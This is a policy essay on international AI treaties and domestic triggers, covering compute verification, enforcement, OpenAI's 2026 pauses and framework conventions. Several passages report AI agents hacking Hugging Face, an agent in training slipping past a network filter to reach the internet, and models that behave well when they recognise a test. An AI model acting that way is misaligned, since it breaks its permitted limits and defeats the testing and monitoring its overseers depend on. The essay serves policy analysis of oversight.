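The hardest technical problem is telling permitted work from forbidden work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges this difficulty. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes one solution. A small group of chips can answer a customer's question without contacting the rest of the data center, while frontier training needs many groups to keep exchanging information. If inspectors could confirm that the groups stayed separate,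 they could rule out frontier training without seeing any confidential data. Reinforcement learning may be harder to rule out, because much of it consists of the model generating answers, as it does for customers.

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires operators to switch off a cluster if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. A government could therefore enforce a very strict treaty with today's methods, but it would lose much of the useful work the chips do. Better verification would mainly allow a less restrictive treaty, so governments that dislike strict limits have as much reason to fund it as those that want them.

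More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, the AI Futures Project reported. Governments also need people who can use these tools. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has yet put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI.

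### Secret projects and cheating

A secret project could be much smaller than a leading data center. Suppose a government hid 8,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of full speed. In a year they would perform 10^26 operations, enough to reach California's threshold for a frontier model. The chips would cost about $250 million at the 2025 price. At Horinger's efficiency they would use about 17 megawatts, little enough to hide in an industrial area. They would have only a tenth of Horinger's computing power, so the first register of chips would have to be very accurate.

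Satellites might miss such a site, so inspectors would depend heavily on sales records and on what people report. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Its notes cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the resources to develop a frontier model. If so few people have the skills, a secret project might have to recruit someone whose disappearance others would notice.

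That estimate dates from 2025. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a future project might need few experts, and the draft's plan to track researchers' jobs and whereabouts wouldn't reveal what AI agents were doing. Whistleblowers also take great risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons program in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections, called challenge inspections, a year in each country. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would first have to approve each one, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, which makes it harder for a suspect's allies to block one. Even so, no member has ever requested one under that convention,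 partly because accusing another state is politically risky. A treaty that relies on challenge inspections should make some of them routine.

Some critics think the treaty would restrain only one side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat while US courts force American companies to comply. The institute cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War as precedents. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, the institute's Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control agreements altogether.

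The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a different account of Chinese thinking. It reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Both accounts could be true, since China might welcome a treaty it could evade but distrust one it couldn't. China's response to a serious proposal for inspections would therefore be more informative than its general support for AI safety.

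The historical examples support inspections more than they support having no treaty. Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War reported violations, but governments didn't enforce the terms. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, but destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which had them. It would be reckless for either the United States or China to sign a treaty that depended on the other's word.

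Even good monitoring is useful only if both sides want it. The War on the Rocks article explains that declaring training runs to each other makes sense if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if each would lose more from an emergency response to a rival's surprise than it would gain from secrecy. If a short lead could decide everything, each side would have a much stronger reason to hide its best work.

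### Surveillance and concentrated power

Monitoring research affects individuals more directly than monitoring chips, which affects mainly companies and governments. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let the agency interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Members would have to outlaw funding, teaching or publishing banned research, which includes some improvements to algorithms. In the United States, such a ban would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The draft's notes mention a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

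A treaty could limit only large training runs and leave research alone. It would be far less intrusive, but better algorithms would soon weaken the limit. Governments that want a pause of a year or two while safety research catches up can probably do without a research ban. A limit that has to last for decades would be hard to maintain without one, so surveillance of researchers is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary pause.

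The agency itself could also become dangerous, because it could halt training runs, see developers' code and decide who gets an exemption. Its director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Two-thirds of the council could also dismiss the director-general. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. Without a veto, a great power could not block an inspection of itself, but the great powers would be less willing to join.

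A freeze would also favor whoever is ahead when it starts. The NPT recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and many of those members resent the division. Under a cap on new training, American companies could keep using models that no one else would be allowed to match. China would have good reason to ask for access to those models or for limits on their use. Without a treaty, however, a few companies or governments might gain even more power, with no outside body to restrain them.

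### Enforcement, withdrawal and the risk of war

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty is enforced first through requests for explanation, extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is violating the treaty to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment. The member doesn't need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterward. Members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, but that promise doesn't bind states outside the treaty.

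International law gives this clause weak support. The UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not obviously an armed attack. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, so an agreement couldn't give its members the right to bomb a country that hadn't joined.

Force may not work either. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq afterward expanded its nuclear work in secret. Bombing a data center would do even less to stop an AI program if its owner had already copied the model. If the owner had nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

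Even if the United States refused to sign a treaty, rivals might still take extreme preventive action against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that such action may become more likely if rivals see US AI development as a severe threat. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries. Inspections could help both sides by showing that a feared project doesn't exist.

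A more modest treaty could exclude force and rely on cutting off chips, services and trade. These penalties work slowly, so they would be most useful against a country still months or years from a dangerous model. No peaceful penalty in these drafts would be fast enough to stop a country that was days away. Limits therefore need to be well below the level people think is dangerous, to give other states time to respond.

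Withdrawal creates the same problem. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice, which would be plenty of time to train an AI model. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, the state could still be a target for strikes. A state that planned to build superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, and an honest one might refuse to join a treaty it could leave only by giving up its AI industry. Governments might find a shorter treaty with an expiry date easier to accept.

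### Whether states already have a legal duty

Druzin and colleagues think states already have a duty to reduce catastrophic AI risk, even without a new treaty. Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that company leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

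Existing case law partly supports such a duty. In 1949, in a case about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. In July 2025 the court advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A similar duty could apply to a government that knows a company on its territory may lose control of an AI system that could harm people abroad. The incidents of 2026 and the UN panel's warnings make it harder for a government to say it didn't know about the risk.

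But due diligence requires only reasonable effort, so the duty would still be vague. Courts can sometimes make a general duty more specific. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court could take that figure from a broad scientific and political consensus, but no such consensus exists on how much compute or risk is too much.

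The International Court of Justice can't hear a dispute between states unless both accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI without their consent, as it did on climate change. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but it could give national courts and negotiators a clearer statement of what states owe each other. A government would still have to agree before foreign inspectors could enter its data centers.

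## Starting with light rules and tightening them

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreign inspectors into its data centers soon. But they might accept light duties now, and stricter ones that would apply only if the danger grew. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends a similar course for AI policy generally: "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve."

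A promise to strengthen the rules later is worth little if lawmakers have to find the political will again. A *trigger* is meant to solve this problem. It is an observable event or test result that brings a stricter rule into force without a new vote or treaty.

### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs a measurement, someone to judge it, a consequence that follows automatically, and a condition for lifting the stricter rule. Here is an invented example:

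| Part | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Measurement | During training or testing, a frontier model reaches a computer outside its test environment without permission. The developer must report this within 24 hours. |
| Judge | A public AI institute with access to the developer's logs decides within three days whether it happened. If the institute misses the deadline, the halt begins anyway. |
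| Automatic consequence | The developer stops training the model and stops letting it use tools, except in safety tests. The developer can appeal, but the halt continues in the meantime. |
| Condition for lifting | The institute confirms that the developer has fixed the cause, and outside testers try for two weeks to get a model out and fail. The halt ends after 90 days unless the institute publishes reasons for extending it. |

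The institute in this example only has to establish what happened, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the trigger would miss a dangerous model that had not yet escaped, and would sometimes stop work after a harmless accident. A government would probably also want triggers based on tests of what models can do or on how much AI speeds up AI research.

A trigger based on capability has to be set below the dangerous level, because models keep improving while people respond. Suppose a measured ability doubles every four months, and testing a model, confirming the result and halting work take a total of two months. The trigger then has to be no higher than 71% of the dangerous level. If governments needed a year to negotiate a response, the trigger would have to be no higher than 12.5%, and would probably apply to many harmless models. Agreeing on the response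 in advance therefore allows a less restrictive threshold. METR has published a template safety policy for developers that includes "pre-hazard" thresholds and an early-warning protocol.

The definition of harm matters too. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A trigger based on that definition would miss many disasters that California's law covers, since its thresholds are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

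### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose an international trigger in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work like this:

1. Public AI safety institutes in the member countries set a threshold of training compute and revise it over time.
2. A developer that trains a model above the threshold has to let an institute test it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Auditors also check the developer's security and its management of risk.
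3. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must make sure that its development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military models, and its drafters think it could work only if the United States and China joined. Unlike several other drafts, it makes no exception for an international laboratory to build models that nobody else may build.

An earlier version of the proposal, in TIME, explains how a conditional treaty deals with disagreement about timing. Some people think a pause is premature because AI that could escape human control may be a long way off. Others fear that a breakthrough could produce such AI after a few months of training, which would leave no time to write a treaty. Both groups could sign a treaty that restricts little until the danger is close. A president who thinks the danger is overblown should expect the strict part never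 to apply.

This is a good answer to people who disagree about dates, but they also have to trust whoever decides that the date has arrived. The TIME article said in late 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level at which people could lose control of it. Less than two years later, Amodei was warning that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. If governments had signed the treaty in 2024, their institutes might now be arguing about whether to invoke it.

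The treaty's wording is also unclear about the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does. After an inconclusive test, an institute might be unable to reach either conclusion. The treaty would be fairly light if development could continue in that case, but it could amount to a ban on models above the threshold if development had to stop, because nobody knows how to prove that such a model is safe.

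The TIME version would require developers to show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure it takes from nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% ceiling per month, which is about 6,000 times higher. Regulators could not use any existing test to determine whether a frontier model met the 0.002% limit.

### Whether a trigger would work in time

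Models that recognize when they are being tested may behave well enough to avoid setting off a trigger. Scholefield and her coauthors note that small changes to a test's wording can also change the result, and that testers can't anticipate every dangerous ability. The UK's AI institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

People can also accept a test result and still dispute what it means. If a model answers difficult biology questions, they may disagree about whether it could help an amateur make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti proposes designing tests around the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act. For example, a randomized trial could compare how far non-experts get with and without the model's help. This would be more convincing than a quiz, but it would take longer and the organizers would have to keep it safe.

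Disputes would be harder to settle between countries. An institute may get full access only to models built in its own country, so the United States would have to accept China's findings about Chinese models, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work. Joint tests of less sensitive models could build some trust before either country had to rely on the other's findings.

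Companies also face pressure to raise the threshold once a valuable model approaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its rules while its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for revising them, since much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is changing its rules for good reasons or because the change suits it.

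In September OpenAI announced that its model Astra had crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that crossing a "Critical" threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release. A law that relies on thresholds therefore has to specify what must happen when a model crosses one, as carefully as it specifies how to measure the model's capabilities.

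A law could also make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, an institute could lower a threshold immediately but would have to publish its reasons and wait six months before raising it. This would protect the rule from pressure when a company most wants an exception, but a threshold that was set too low would stay in force for longer.

Companies may hide incidents if reporting one stops their work while competitors continue. Halting every developer with a comparable model would remove that disadvantage, but careful companies would then have to stop because of a careless one's mistake. Heavy penalties for hiding incidents and protection for whistleblowers would help deter concealment under either rule.

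The trigger works only if someone notices the danger, the developer reports it, the judge confirms it and the halt works. If each step succeeds 90% of the time once the previous ones have, the trigger works about 66% of the time. In the earlier calculation about waiting, with a 5% chance of danger, strict rules would then be worth adopting immediately if the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 112 times the cost of the rules. A trigger makes waiting safer, but someone who puts a very high value on human survival could still want some strict rules now.

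### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

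On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in a network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

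OpenAI has also built something close to a trigger into its daily work. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach. The monitoring adds a substantial amount of compute, roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

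These episodes are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice and survive. They also show that a company can state fairly specific conditions for resuming it. Regulators could reuse many of these measures, including the monitoring and the 30-minute rule.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that a legal trigger would work. OpenAI itself noticed the incidents, judged how serious they were and decided when it had done enough. It told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but no outsider could have held it to that. The pauses were also short, and a company that accepts an 11-day delay might go to court to fight one that lasts 11 months.

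Competitors didn't pause with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its own guardrails sufficient to prevent the behavior that might require a pause. Anthropic may have been right, but a legal trigger would have to bind even a company that thought it didn't need to pause. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the government with the most power to create such a trigger doesn't currently want one.

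OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it now wants shared limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. It suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

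Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it may not reflect the improvements that matter. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The proposal includes a measurement and a condition for going further, but it doesn't specify where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

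In November, OpenAI began letting staff from four research organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors can gather evidence that a regulator would need, but until a law gives someone the power to act on it, the company still decides whether to stop.

### Ozone, climate and Singapore's proposal

On September 26, 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested that the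 world might need an institution to set common technical standards.

The ozone and climate treaties both began as framework conventions, with principles first and limits later, but the results were very different.

| | Talks began | Framework convention | First binding limits | Limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1982 | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989 |
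| Climate | 1991 | UN climate convention, May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | February 2005 |

The Vienna Convention mainly required states to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals thought to damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. This was before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica. In 1990 governments decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

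Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits quickly because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without another round of ratification. The protocol also banned members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, later, money to help them switch.

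Substitutes made it much easier to regulate CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. Substitutes also meant that few voters had to give up their refrigerators.

The climate convention had none of these advantages to the same degree. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy and had no cheap substitute in the 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The convention's members never agreed on voting rules, so they make most decisions by consensus, which lets a few countries block stricter rules. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

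Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, just as only a few made the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and members of a treaty could deny outsiders the chips they need. But AI looks more like climate change in how hard it is to find substitutes and how much money is at stake. Narrow systems can replace general-purpose models for some jobs, such as reading medical scans, but probably not for the most profitable ones. A UN convention on AI could therefore easily stay at the level of principles, as the climate convention did for years.

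The convention's designers could reduce that danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* relays advice from the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas to list the later protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating them, and to settle at the start how states will verify compliance. Copying the ozone treaty's two-thirds rule would also help, but the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that other countries could tighten against their wishes.

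Speed is a harder problem. Even the ozone limits took seven years from the first talks to entry into force, compared with the 18 months in the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario. Negotiators would have to write the first AI protocol at the same time as the convention.

The British think tank Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a family of gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. A US-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. Having a text ready shortens the last stage of a negotiation, but it doesn't remove the need for political agreement.

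International talks can be slow even during a disaster. Members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, when COVID-19 had already killed millions of people, and didn't adopt it until May 2025. They left one of the hardest questions, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that they still had to negotiate before any country could sign. They also specified that the organization can't order governments to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

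The result was weak partly because governments wanted different things from the treaty, including fairer access to vaccines, more money for health systems and better supply chains. Singapore's proposal could have the same problem, because Balakrishnan listed loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and wide political and economic disruption as risks to address. Governments would have less to disagree about in a convention with a protocol on loss of control alone.

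### Whether weak rules help or hinder strict ones

People who want a global ban on superintelligence disagree about whether to spend effort on light rules. Those in favor argue that light rules give regulators the means to enforce strict ones later. An agency that already collects incident reports and knows who has the largest chip clusters can enforce a limit much sooner than one starting from nothing. Published tests and protected whistleblowers also make the public more likely to hear about a dangerous model, which could increase support for stronger measures.

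The case against starting with light rules is that campaigners and legislators have limited time, and a weak law may use up their chance to pass a stronger one. Once it passes, opponents of stricter rules can say the problem is solved. Companies may also write vague safety frameworks to avoid being held to specific ones. A model that has passed a mandatory test may seem safer than it is.

Research on persuasion doesn't settle whether passing light rules makes legislatures more willing to pass strict ones later. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review of these experiments by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a weak effect at best, and many studies found no effect or the opposite one. Legislatures also differ from people answering a researcher's request, so even a strong effect would have been only weak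 evidence about how legislatures behave.

American state laws provide examples for both sides. Illinois adopted disclosure rules like California's and added yearly audits, which suggests that a weak law can lead to a stricter one. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models, which may point the other way, since California's example could have made a weaker law easier to defend.

Light rules are most useful to supporters of strict ones when they produce something that a strict rule would need, such as trained inspectors or a register of chips. A law that only requires companies to publish documents does less to provide these. Putting the trigger for strict rules into the same law as the light ones would reduce the risk of complacency, because the legislature would not have to act again. But it would also make that law harder to pass, and campaigners who hold out for a trigger may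 end up with no law at all.

### Whether governments will act only after a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that better summits or clearer principles will bring binding rules, because the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry through a treaty and China won't give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models. They think rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines and giving AI institutes formal emergency powers, with courts able to check how officials use them.

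After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, a light international rule took effect within months, but a binding agreement on preventing accidents took a decade. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and a treaty requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. Governments didn't adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it took effect in 1996.

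The paper came out in March 2026, a few months before AI agents began breaking into real systems. Those incidents led to two non-binding declarations and a channel between Washington and Beijing, which fits the Chernobyl pattern so far. A worse incident might lead to more, but a crisis large enough to overcome the deadlock could be the irreversible harm that the rules were supposed to prevent, so relying on one is risky. Officials might also disagree about its cause, as they did over the origin of COVID-19.

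A draft treaty is worth preparing because it takes little effort and would be useful with or without a crisis. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees an opportunity to act before the next disaster. He wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but he too thinks this needs the support of the United States and China.

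### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It protects people from a strict rule that turns out to be unnecessary, because its supporters have to make their case again with newer evidence. As in the pollution example, adopting a rule early is easier to justify when the rule is easy to undo.

Sunset clauses don't always work as intended. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, but it had let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse on schedule in 2004. Whether a rule survives may depend more on who has political power than on what people have learned.

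If a limit on AI training expired after a fixed period, such as a year, and safety research had made no progress, companies could resume the same dangerous work with more chips. The fixed end date would also give them a reason to wait and lobby instead of fixing the problem. But a limit that ends only when developers prove their models safe might never end, because nobody knows how to prove that.

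A government could choose for each measure whether it expires by default. An emergency halt after an incident could end automatically after 90 days, since officials impose it quickly and may be wrong. A limit on the most dangerous training could stay in force until an institute finds that specific conditions have been met. It would have a public review every year, and the legislature could repeal it at any time. Disclosure duties cost little and could be permanent.

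Regulators should also loosen rules that cover models they weren't meant for. As chips get cheaper, a compute threshold that covers five frontier models this year may cover fifty ordinary ones in three years. Regulators could then exempt types of model that have been used for a long time without causing serious harm, while keeping the threshold for new and more capable ones. They would still need a separate safeguard against smaller models that become dangerous because of better algorithms.
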